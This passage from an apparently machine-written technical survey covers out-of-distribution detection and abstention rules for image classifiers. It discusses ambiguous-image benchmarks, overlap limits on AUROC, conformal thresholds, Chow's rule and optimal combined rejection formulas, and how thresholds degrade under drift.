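AmbiGuess, Weiss and colleagues' method for generating ambiguous images, avoids this circularity. It trains a separate autoencoder on each pair of classes, so a blend of 0 and 7 can't come out looking like a 4. Training pushes the codes for the two classes into separate clusters, and decoding a point between the clusters gives a blend. A discriminator that has learned where each class's codes lie estimates each blend's label probabilities. The method samples more often where a small change in the code makes a large change in the image, which gives more varied blends.

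Networks trained on a mixture of ordinary digits and these blends ranked the two intended digits as the two most likely classes for 95% of new blends. Weiss and colleagues inspected 300 test images from each of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST versions. They found only a few bad digits, such as an obvious 0 with a barely visible line through it. The clothing blends are less realistic because real products don't fall halfway between classes such as shoe and bag.

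They then tested 16 detectors on four kinds of problem input: the ambiguous images, corrupted images, adversarial images (altered slightly to fool a classifier) and invalid images (clothing for the digit networks and digits for the clothing networks). The training data included ambiguous images, so the ambiguous test images were in-distribution by design. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four network designs, each trained five times.

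| Detector | MNIST, ambiguous | MNIST, corrupted | MNIST, invalid | Fashion-MNIST, ambiguous | Fashion-MNIST, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis distance (MDSA) | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Density of activations (LSA) | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

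MDSA measures how far a network's internal activations for an image are from those of training images in the predicted class, after adjusting for how much the activations vary in each direction. It separated invalid images from ordinary digits much better than softmax entropy did. For ambiguous digits, its AUROC was 0.31, which means that when an ambiguous digit was paired with an ordinary one, the ambiguous digit was closer to the training images 69% of the time.

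A score that ignored ambiguity would have an AUROC of about 0.5, so values as low as 0.31 and 0.17 must have another cause. The generated blends may vary less than real handwriting, which would put them closer to the average activations. Or a digit with features of two classes may activate each set of features only moderately. Either way, the ambiguous digits belong to the task, so a low AUROC on them is not a fault in a score meant only to detect foreign inputs. It becomes a problem if the system has no other score to catch them.

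The autoencoder scored each image by how badly it reconstructed it. When trained on digits, it separated clothing from digits almost perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but when trained on clothing, it was no better than chance at detecting digits (0.49). Weiss and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to reproduce complex images can also reproduce simple ones. Density scores have a similar weakness, which is why they fail to reject images of house numbers.

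Ensemble disagreement detected ambiguous digits with an AUROC of 0.84, although in theory ambiguity should not affect it. The AUROC was only 0.57 on Fashion-MNIST, so the effect depends on the data.

Networks trained only on ordinary digits ranked the two intended digits first and second on just 32% of the AmbiGuess blends. Their average entropy on the blends was 0.73, compared with 1.22 for networks trained on the mixture. A classifier's own probabilities are therefore a poor guide to ambiguity when its training data contains no ambiguous inputs. Weiss and colleagues didn't test the 16 detectors on the networks trained only on ordinary digits, so they didn't measure how often a density score would reject the blends. None of the 16 was a GAN discriminator, and the predictions above for discriminators rest on the density-ratio formula alone.

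### Limits set by overlap

Foreign inputs can also be impossible to distinguish from ordinary ones. For example, a handwritten capital O may look exactly like a zero. As a digit it has a clear label, so it isn't ambiguous in Weiss and colleagues' sense, but the image doesn't show whether the writer meant a digit or a letter. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that such overlap rules out perfect detection.

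The size of the unavoidable error depends on the overlap. Suppose a share e of OOD inputs has exactly the same distribution as ID inputs. As with the test sets that contained familiar objects, ID inputs win half of the comparisons with those inputs and at most all of the comparisons with the rest. Therefore

AUROC ≤ e/2 + (1 − e) = 1 − e/2

This ceiling applies to every score, even one computed with complete knowledge of both distributions. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 95% of the OOD inputs that follow the ID distribution, so FPR95 is at least 0.95e. If e is 20%, AUROC can't exceed 0.90, and FPR95 can't be below 19%.

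If the OOD inputs overlap with only one class, the ceiling on AUROC is higher. Suppose 20% of OOD inputs are Os that look exactly like zeros, and 10% of ID inputs are zeros. A random pair of one ID and one OOD input is a zero and an O only 2% of the time, so the ceiling is 0.99. But accepting 95% of ID inputs means accepting at least half the zeros, and therefore at least half the Os, so FPR95 is at least 10%.

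An AUROC of 0.90 can also come from a bad score when the ID and OOD input distributions don't overlap. Suppose 10% of ID inputs are ambiguous, and a confidence score ranks them below every OOD input and the other 90% above. AUROC is then 0.90, but FPR95 is 100%, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs has to accept half the ambiguous ones and therefore every OOD input.

If the ambiguous inputs instead had the same distribution of scores as the OOD inputs, a threshold that accepted half of them would also accept half the OOD inputs.

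| Situation | AUROC | FPR95 | Applies to every score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of OOD inputs are distributed like ID inputs | 0.90 at most | 19% at least | Yes |
| 20% of OOD inputs look like zeros, which are 10% of ID inputs | 0.99 at most | 10% at least | Yes |
| 10% of ID inputs score below all OOD inputs, the rest above | 0.90 | 100% | No |
| 10% of ID inputs score like OOD inputs, the rest above | 0.95 | 50% | No |

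FPR95 can change abruptly with the share of ambiguous inputs. Suppose 4% of ID inputs score below every OOD input and the rest score above. A threshold can then reject every OOD input and still accept 95% of ID inputs, so FPR95 is zero. If the share is 6%, accepting 95% of ID inputs means accepting every OOD input too, so FPR95 is 100%, although AUROC falls only from 0.96 to 0.94. A detector tested on carefully cleaned data could therefore have a much higher FPR95 on data with slightly more ambiguous inputs.

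### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

A system could respond differently to foreign and ambiguous inputs if it had reliable separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the two can't be split exactly, partly because researchers define them in conflicting ways. For example, a model might have narrowed an input down to two possibilities, that the label is certainly 0 or that it is certainly 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, it is at its maximum. If it means how many possibilities remain, it is close to zero. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar inputs the model has seen.

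Kirchhof and colleagues also cite a 2024 comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The aleatoric estimates detected OOD inputs about as well as the epistemic ones did. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore recommend first identifying the task, such as abstaining, and then choosing whichever scores help with it.

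A high correlation doesn't have to mean that the estimates are wrong, because the true quantities may be correlated too. Noisy labels carry less information, so a model trained on them has more left to learn. To measure this, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, used known random processes to generate labels for the inputs of 13 real datasets, which let them calculate how uncertain an ideal learner would be. The true noise and the true spread of plausible predictions had an average correlation of 0.42.

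For an ensemble of neural networks, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.36, slightly weaker than the correlation between the true quantities under this definition. For one of the 17 methods, the correlation was 1.00, so the second estimate added nothing to the ranking. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the problem is real but less severe than the earlier comparison suggested. But they tested models that predict numbers instead of classes, so the results may not carry over to image classifiers.

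Some newer designs reduce the correlation between epistemic and aleatoric estimates. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains separate parts of a network to predict avoidable error and label ambiguity, and reports much weaker correlations on five datasets. In the same study, the aleatoric estimates followed ambiguity in human annotations or in the source texts, while the epistemic ones responded more to prediction errors and the amount of data. Weak correlation alone wouldn't show this, since two random numbers are also uncorrelated. Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, changed how a network represents uncertainty about its class probabilities. On Dirty-MNIST, the epistemic uncertainties for ambiguous digits and for clothing overlapped under the standard version of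 their method, and the new version separated them.

The problem may get worse in larger networks. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes epistemic collapse, in which estimated epistemic uncertainty vanishes as a network grows. The remaining uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, even for inputs poorly covered by its training data. The study also notes that the best uncertainty measure for a task is often not the one theory predicts.

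Even accurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty may not detect foreign inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on measurements of white wine and tested whether epistemic uncertainty could identify red wine. The two methods that had best matched the true uncertainty both had an AUROC of 0.98, but so did simple distance from the training data. When the researchers compared only red and white wines equally far from the training data, a task much more like near-OOD detection, the AUROCs of those two methods fell to 0.53 and 0.55. The neural network ensemble, which had matched the true uncertainty less well, reached 0.67. A classifier trained on both kinds of wine reached 0.95, so the measurements contained enough information to tell most of the wines apart.

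## From a score to a rule for abstaining

A score only ranks inputs, so a system also needs a threshold to decide when to abstain. Its designers usually have to choose the threshold without examples of the OOD inputs the system will receive. They do have ID inputs, which are enough to control how often the system abstains on ordinary inputs.

### Setting a threshold with ID data alone

The designers set aside a calibration set of ID inputs that played no part in training. They score these inputs and place the threshold so that about 5% of the scores fall below it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a version of this procedure with an exact guarantee. For a new input x and n calibration inputs, the conformal p-value is

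p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score no higher than x) / (n + 1)

The system abstains when p(x) is at most α, the largest share of ID inputs it may refuse. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 calibration images, it abstains on any input whose score is below the 50th-lowest calibration score.

If the new input is also ID, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so it lands in the lowest 50 with probability 50/1,001, just under 5%. This holds for any score, as long as the new input and the calibration inputs come from the same distribution.

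The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that the designers might have collected. For the one they actually have, the share of ID inputs refused could be higher or lower. It follows a Beta distribution, which gives these ranges:

| Calibration images | Share of ID inputs refused, for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% to 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

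Bates and colleagues point out that a guarantee that holds only on average may not satisfy a company that has paid for a single dataset and will use it for years. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the Beta distribution to choose a more cautious threshold, so that the share refused exceeds α with probability at most δ. With 1,000 calibration images, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the threshold moves from the 50th-lowest score to the 41st-lowest, and the average share refused drops to 4.1%. The lower threshold also lets more OOD inputs through. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes this loss of power as the usual result of the stronger guarantee.

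None of these guarantees covers the share of OOD inputs that the system catches. A random score could satisfy them by refusing 5% of ID inputs, but it would also refuse only 5% of OOD inputs. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a similar bound on false alarms and notes that it does not limit misses. In practice, detectors in the OpenOOD benchmark accept between 32% and 91% of OOD inputs when the threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, as Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) report in *ASAT*. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that choosing a threshold that balances false alarms against misses requires OOD data.

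### When OOD inputs are rare

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. Its rule accepts 95% of ID inputs and 5% of OOD inputs. These rates would be excellent on most benchmarks.

| | ID inputs | OOD inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 4,995 | 95 | 5,090 |
| Accepted | 94,905 | 5 | 94,910 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 refusals, or about 2%, are OOD. If an expert spends one minute on each refused input, finding one OOD input takes about 54 minutes on average. But the refusals reduce the share of OOD inputs from 1 in 1,000 inputs received to about 1 in 19,000 accepted. Whether that is worth the expert's time depends on how much harm an accepted OOD input would do.

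Even if a better score caught all 100 OOD inputs at this threshold, 98% of refusals would still be ID, so the system has to refuse fewer ID inputs. If a lower threshold refused 0.1% of them, about 100 images, and still caught 80 OOD inputs, about 44% of refusals would be OOD. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it is a poor measure of how well a score performs at such a low ID refusal rate.

If inputs arrive in batches, the designers can directly limit the share of refusals that are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values in a batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, on average, at most a share α of the flagged inputs will be ID. But flagging 100 of 100,000 inputs with α = 0.1 requires p-values of at most 0.0001. The smallest possible p-value is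 1/(n + 1), so the calibration set must contain at least 9,999 images, and nearly all of them must score higher than every flagged input.

### Coverage, selective risk and Chow's rule

Rejecting OOD inputs does not prevent every error, because a classifier also makes mistakes on ID inputs. If the classifier in the example is wrong on 2% of the ID inputs it accepts, it makes about 1,900 errors on them and only five on OOD inputs. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) describes OOD detection as a weak form of the real task, because even a perfect detector does not prevent any of the errors on ID inputs.

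Two quantities measure the performance of a system that can abstain. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. A system that accepts 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. A lower curve is better, and the area under it summarizes performance over all thresholds.

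Chow's rule, from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), gives the best tradeoff between errors and refusals when all inputs are ID. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a refusal costs ε, and a right answer costs nothing. If the most likely class has probability 0.8, answering has an expected cost of 0.2. The system should abstain when this expected cost exceeds ε:

1 − max P(y | x) > ε

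If an error is ten times as bad as a refusal, ε is 0.1, and the system answers only when its confidence is at least 0.9. The rule is optimal because it chooses the action with the lower expected loss for each input. However, it requires the true class probabilities. A softmax output only estimates these, and they don't exist for OOD inputs.

Some error targets require many refusals however good the score is. Suppose always answering gives an error rate μ, and the target for selective risk is α. Even if every refused input would have been an error, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that the system must refuse at least

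(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its inputs. The paper applies this to language models that pick out names in text. For a target of 0.10, a large model with a risk of 0.24 must refuse at least 15.6% of inputs, and a smaller one with a risk of 0.42 must refuse at least 35.6%. Designers can calculate this limit before they build a rejection score, and drop the project if they can't afford that many refusals.

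One can also use labeled calibration data to choose a confidence threshold that meets a target for selective risk, but selective risk can rise as the threshold rises. If a system accepts 100 inputs and gets five wrong, a stricter threshold that removes 50 correct answers doubles the risk to 10%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives a bound for such cases that depends on how stable the chosen threshold is when the calibration data change slightly. Like the guarantee for refused ID inputs, this bound assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

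### The optimal rule when both kinds of mistake matter

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend Chow's rule to a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. They assign a cost c_in to refusing an ID input, c_out to accepting an OOD input, and 1 − c_in − c_out to a wrong answer on an accepted ID input. The best rule is to abstain when

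(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − max P(y | x)) + c_out × p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x) > c_in

The first term is the classifier's chance of error on an ID input, weighted by the penalty for an error. The second is the inverse of the density ratio, weighted by the penalty for accepting an OOD input. This inverse is large for inputs that are much more common among OOD data. Either term alone can be large enough to make the system abstain. The system also abstains wherever p_ID(x) is zero.

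The proof compares accepting and refusing each input x. Accepting x adds (1 − c_in − c_out) × p_ID(x) × (1 − max P(y | x)) + c_out × p_OOD(x) to the total expected loss, while refusing it adds c_in × p_ID(x). Refusing gives a lower loss when the first amount is larger, and dividing both amounts by p_ID(x) gives the rule.

If c_out is zero, the second term disappears and Chow's rule remains, with ε = c_in / (1 − c_in). If c_in and c_out add up to one, ID errors have zero weight and the rule depends only on the density ratio.

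These weights also reflect how common each kind of input is. Suppose c_in and c_out are both 0.1, so the weight on an ID error is 0.8. If only 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, these weights mean that accepting an OOD input does about 125 times as much harm as an ID error, even though c_out is only an eighth of the weight on an ID error.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, shows why confidence alone is not enough. It describes a classifier for which all known classes are equally likely on every input. With ten known classes, its confidence is always 0.1, so no confidence threshold can separate an input with a 1% chance of belonging to an unseen eleventh class from one with a 99% chance.

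Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, reach a similar rule from a different starting point. They require the system to accept at least a share t of ID inputs, and minimize

(1 − α) × selective risk + α × share of OOD inputs accepted

Here α is the relative importance of accepted OOD inputs, and selective risk counts only ID inputs. The optimal rule ranks inputs by

s(x) = r(x) + (α × t / (1 − α)) × p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

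where r(x) is the classifier's expected loss on x, or one minus its confidence if every error costs the same. This score runs the other way round from a discriminator score, so the system abstains when s(x) is too high. With t = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the density ratio has a weight of 0.9.

This formula does not contain the share of OOD inputs, which is convenient because that share is often unknown and can change. But someone still has to choose α, and a sensible choice depends on how many OOD inputs the system will receive.

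### Estimating the optimal rule

Franc and colleagues also prove that no algorithm learning from ID data alone can guarantee a nearly optimal rule for every pair of ID and OOD distributions, however many examples it has. The same ID examples are compatible with any OOD distribution, and different OOD distributions require different rules. A discriminator is trained with negatives that stand in for the missing OOD data, and choosing them amounts to guessing the OOD distribution.

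Unlabeled inputs recorded from a working system offer better evidence. If a share π of them are OOD, then

p_mix(x) / p_ID(x) = π × p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x) + (1 − π)

This is the same algebra as in Kliger and Fleishman's mixture generator. A discriminator can learn the ratio on the left by separating known ID inputs from the recorded ones. Subtracting 1 − π and dividing by π then gives the ratio used in the optimal rule.

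The value of π is usually unknown. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate it with a few inputs that are certainly ID, for which the ratio on the left should equal 1 − π. Franc and colleagues instead change the last step of the discriminator. If half the recorded inputs are OOD and the two samples are equally large, the best discriminator never gives an input more than a 67% chance of coming from the known ID sample, because even an ordinary input could have come from the recorded sample. Their version learns this maximum from the data, while an ordinary discriminator fixes it at 100%.

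Narasimhan and colleagues also tested the rule without OOD training data, using existing OOD scores in place of the density ratio. One was a residual score, which measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the directions in which the training features mainly vary. The other was the size of the feature vector. The table gives the area under a risk-coverage curve for ImageNet, where lower is better. Half the test images were OOD, and accepting an OOD image counted three times as much as an error on an ID image. SIRC is an older method that multiplies functions of the two scores.

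| OOD dataset | Softmax confidence | SIRC, residual score | Optimal formula, residual score | Optimal formula, feature size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| LSUN | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.257 |
| CelebA | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Colorectal tissue | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| iNaturalist plants | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.219 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
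| OpenImage-O | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.215 | 0.222 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

With the residual score, the formula did best on five of the eight datasets and worst of the first three methods on the other three. With feature size, it did worse than plain softmax confidence on all eight. A formula that is optimal for the true density ratio can therefore do worse than softmax confidence when a poor substitute replaces the ratio.

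Training on the wrong outliers caused a similar problem. In one test, CIFAR-100 was the ID dataset and house numbers from SVHN were the OOD test set. A version trained on unlabeled data that included OpenImages photographs had an area of 0.315, slightly worse than softmax confidence at 0.307. The version that used only ID data and the residual score had an area of 0.205.

Franc and colleagues used a more favorable setup, in which the unlabeled data contained images from the same OOD dataset as the test data. Their measure is the mean of selective risk and the share of OOD inputs accepted, averaged over all ID acceptance rates. The table gives this measure in percent for ImageNet. All rows that use a density ratio use the same estimate.

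| Rule | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| Density ratio alone | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| SIRC with density ratio | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| Optimal formula with density ratio | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Optimal formula with ASH score | 18.7 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 8.7 |

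Combining softmax confidence and the density ratio with the formula roughly halved the risk of using either score alone. This supports the theory, because each score was mediocre by itself. Replacing the ratio with ASH, a score that needs no OOD data, removed much of the improvement on every dataset and all of it on SSB-hard. If a system has no recorded examples of the kind of OOD input it will meet, its results will probably be closer to those in the last row.

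Most of SIRC's disadvantage in the table came from its two settings, which users choose with a rule of thumb. When Franc and colleagues tuned both methods on the test data, using a ratio learned from pure OOD examples, SIRC scored 6.6 on SSB-hard and the optimal formula scored 5.9. On NINCO the two were practically equal. However, tuning on test data isn't possible in practice.

### One combined score or two thresholds

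Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend a simpler combination, s₂, which multiplies the discriminator score by the classifier's confidence. If both numbers are accurate probabilities, s₂ is the probability that the input is ID and the classifier labels it correctly. Abstaining when s₂ is below a threshold is then Chow's rule with every OOD input counted as an ordinary error.

They consider s₂ the safest choice when nothing is known about the OOD inputs, because it is high only if both the discriminator and the classifier give high values. In their tests with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, s₂ lowered the mean FPR95 from 19.6% to 16.0%. With CIFAR-100, it raised the mean from 31.9% to 33.0%, because an increase from 10.8% to 37.3% on house numbers outweighed an improvement on near-OOD images. FPR95 also penalizes s₂ for rejecting ambiguous ID images, though the system may be right to reject them.

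The table shows how the product treats some invented inputs. It also gives the two terms of Narasimhan and colleagues' formula with c_in and c_out both set to 0.1, so the system abstains when the two terms add up to more than 0.1. The density ratio comes from the discriminator score, assuming equal numbers of training images and negatives.

| Input | Discriminator score | Confidence | Product | Error term | OOD term |
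|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Ambiguous digit | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.400 | 0.002 |
| Near-OOD | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.320 | 0.011 |
| Far-OOD | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 9.900 |

The product correctly ranks the clear digit highest and the far-OOD input lowest. But it gives 0.49 to the ambiguous digit, which belongs to the task, and 0.54 to the near-OOD input, which doesn't, so a threshold of 0.52 would reject the digit and accept the near-OOD input. A threshold of 0.6 would reject both, but their products are too similar to show why each was rejected.

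The product also ignores how rare OOD inputs are. The discriminator trained on equal numbers of ID inputs and negatives, so its score of 0.01 is the probability that an input is ID if half of all inputs are OOD. If only 1 in 1,000 is OOD, and the OOD inputs resemble the negatives, an input with this score has a 91% chance of being ID. Correcting for this changes the last three products to 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, so the far-OOD input would score highest of the three. The system should still refuse it if accepting an OOD input would be very harmful, but s₂ has no separate term for that harm.

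Separate thresholds for the discriminator score and the confidence let the system give a reason for each refusal. Suppose it requires a discriminator score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.7. It then refuses the far-OOD input as foreign and the ambiguous digit as uncertain. It also refuses the near-OOD input as uncertain, although that input should be refused as foreign. Raising the discriminator threshold to 0.95 would correct this, but only if the discriminator has learned to separate near-OOD from ID inputs well enough that few ID inputs score below 0.95.

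Using two thresholds also rejects more ID inputs than using either alone. If each accepts 95% of ID inputs, together they accept between 90% and 95%, depending on how much their rejections overlap.

Separate thresholds on the chance of error and the OOD ratio are generally worse than the optimal formula for deciding whether to abstain. In the example, the formula allows a chance of error of up to 0.125 if the OOD ratio is zero, and an OOD ratio of up to 1 if the chance of error is zero. Separate thresholds at these values would accept an input with a chance of error of 0.12 and a ratio of 0.9, even though the formula's two terms add up to 0.186, above the limit of 0.1. A system can avoid this by using the sum to decide whether to abstain, then comparing the two terms to decide what to do next.

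### When the reason matters

If the same person reviews every refused input, one combined score is enough. The reason for a refusal matters when different reasons call for different actions, as in the earlier example of ultrasound diagnosis. Retaking a scan helps if the first one showed the wrong part of the body, but wastes time if the patient's condition is itself ambiguous.

An ambiguous input may not need a refusal. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which inputs to accept and a second to decide how many labels to give for each. Such a system could use a discriminator to reject shoes and then answer "4 or 9" for an ambiguous digit. If it had only the product, it would have to treat that digit like the near-OOD input.

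Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, tested whether better OOD detection leads to more useful abstention. They trained networks on fetal ultrasound images, mainly to recognize whether an image showed the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. They trained other networks on the same images to predict the scanner, the type of image, or the mother's body mass index group. They used eight ways of measuring uncertainty on each of the four tasks, with five training runs for each combination, for a total of 160 networks.

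The first test used two new sets of images of the same four body parts, one from another site with similar scanners and one from African clinics with less advanced equipment. These images are covariate-shifted, although the study calls them OOD. For almost every uncertainty measure, the networks trained to recognize scanners had the highest AUROC for separating the new images from the original ones. That makes sense, because recognizing a scanner requires attention to texture and noise.

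The second test used images of other body parts, for which none of the four labels is right. Networks trained on the main task were by far the best at detecting such images from the original collection. The scanner networks were slightly better on images from the other site, possibly because some of these were taken with different probes or procedures.

The researchers then used each network's uncertainty to decide when the body-part classifier should abstain on the covariate-shifted images, and measured the classifier's accuracy on the remaining images at every coverage level. Uncertainty from the networks trained on body parts generally gave better results than uncertainty from the scanner networks, even though its AUROC was lower.

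A classifier can still be right about an image from an unfamiliar scanner. If it recognizes a femur in a grainy image, refusing that image only adds to a clinician's work. The classifier was less accurate on the new images overall, so detecting them had some value, but the scanner networks had learned nothing about which ones it would get wrong. Wong and colleagues recommend judging a score by OOD detection if it is meant to warn that incoming data have changed, and by abstention if it is meant to refer difficult cases to a clinician.

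The study did not test a separate discriminator, but its finding probably applies to one too, because a discriminator can also respond to the source of an image but not to what makes it hard to classify. The result might have been different if the abstention test had included images of other body parts, for which every answer is wrong. A clinic that receives such images as well as hard-to-classify ones has a reason to keep both kinds of score.

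### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold guarantee holds only while new ID inputs resemble the calibration set. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that, across 96 settings covering images, text and documents, thresholds set on training data to refuse 10% of ID inputs refused an average of 19.4% of ID test inputs. A small difference between two ID samples can therefore nearly double the number of needless refusals. Because the study compares training data with test data, it doesn't show how quickly a threshold goes out of date in use.

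A system could look for such changes by combining the p-values of a batch of inputs. Fisher's test does this by adding up their logarithms, but it assumes that the p-values are independent, and conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set. If that set contains unusually high scores, every new input looks slightly suspicious. Bates and colleagues calculate that when the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time. They also provide a corrected version of the test.

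Recent inputs used to update the threshold may include OOD ones, so Balachandran adds a small correction. To refuse at most a share α of ID inputs when a share π of all inputs are OOD, the system refuses the lowest-scoring α(1 − π) of all inputs. With α = 10% and π = 5%, it refuses 9.5 of every 100 inputs. Since 95 of those 100 are ID, the system would refuse 10% of ID inputs even if every refused input were ID.

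The method estimates an upper limit for π without labels and adds a margin for sampling error. It kept ID refusals within the 10% limit in all 1,695 test cases affected by drift, and the average was 4.2%. However, it was conservative and caught a median of only 67% of the OOD inputs that a threshold set with perfect knowledge would have caught.

Balachandran proves that some loss is unavoidable without labels. Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs, of which 50 are OOD and look exactly like the lowest-scoring 10% of ID inputs. The low-scoring group then contains 145 inputs, 95 ID and 50 OOD. But the same 1,000 inputs could all be ID if ID inputs had drifted toward lower scores, and then the system could refuse at most 100 of them without breaking its 10% limit on refusing ID inputs. The two cases are indistinguishable without labels, so the system can refuse at most 100 of the 145 and therefore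 catches about 69% of the OOD inputs at best.

Some detectors update the score by storing recent inputs that look OOD and comparing new ones with them. If a batch contains no OOD inputs, the detector stores its most unusual ID inputs instead. Similar ID inputs then look more like OOD inputs, so it stores those too. In streams where OOD inputs were uncommon and came in bursts, over 90% of the stored "OOD" examples were ID, and AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. When the detector chose what to store by comparing inputs only with a fixed set of ID data, at most 11.1% of the stored examples were ID. Even then, the stored examples didn't improve detection in these experiments.

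Human labels can resolve the uncertainty that unlabeled data leave. In Yamada and colleagues' system, people label every input the system refuses and a random 20% of those it accepts. Each OOD input found among the accepted ones counts five times, because people check only a fifth of them. The system uses these counts to estimate the share of OOD inputs it accepts, then picks the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate plus a safety margin below 5%. It also retrains the score from time to time on the OOD inputs it has found.

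With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution (ID) dataset and an unchanging mix of out-of-distribution (OOD) images, the system accepted fewer than 5% of the OOD images, while a fixed threshold set on ID data accepted far more than 5%. Retraining the score as well as changing the threshold let the system accept more ID inputs than changing the threshold alone. When the OOD images switched from ones far from the training data to ones near it, the system accepted more than 5% of them until it had collected enough of the new kind.

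The proven guarantee applies only while the OOD distribution stays the same, and it covers a more cautious version of the method than the one used in the experiments. The cautious version could take a long time to accept any input. With 100 candidate thresholds and a 10% chance of failure, its safety margin drops below 5% only after people have found more than 25,000 OOD inputs. The experimental version used a smaller margin, which would require about 700 OOD inputs. One in five inputs in the main experiments was OOD, so 700 could turn up within 3,500 inputs. If only 1 in 1,000 were OOD, people would have to label about 700,000 inputs before the system accepted its first one.
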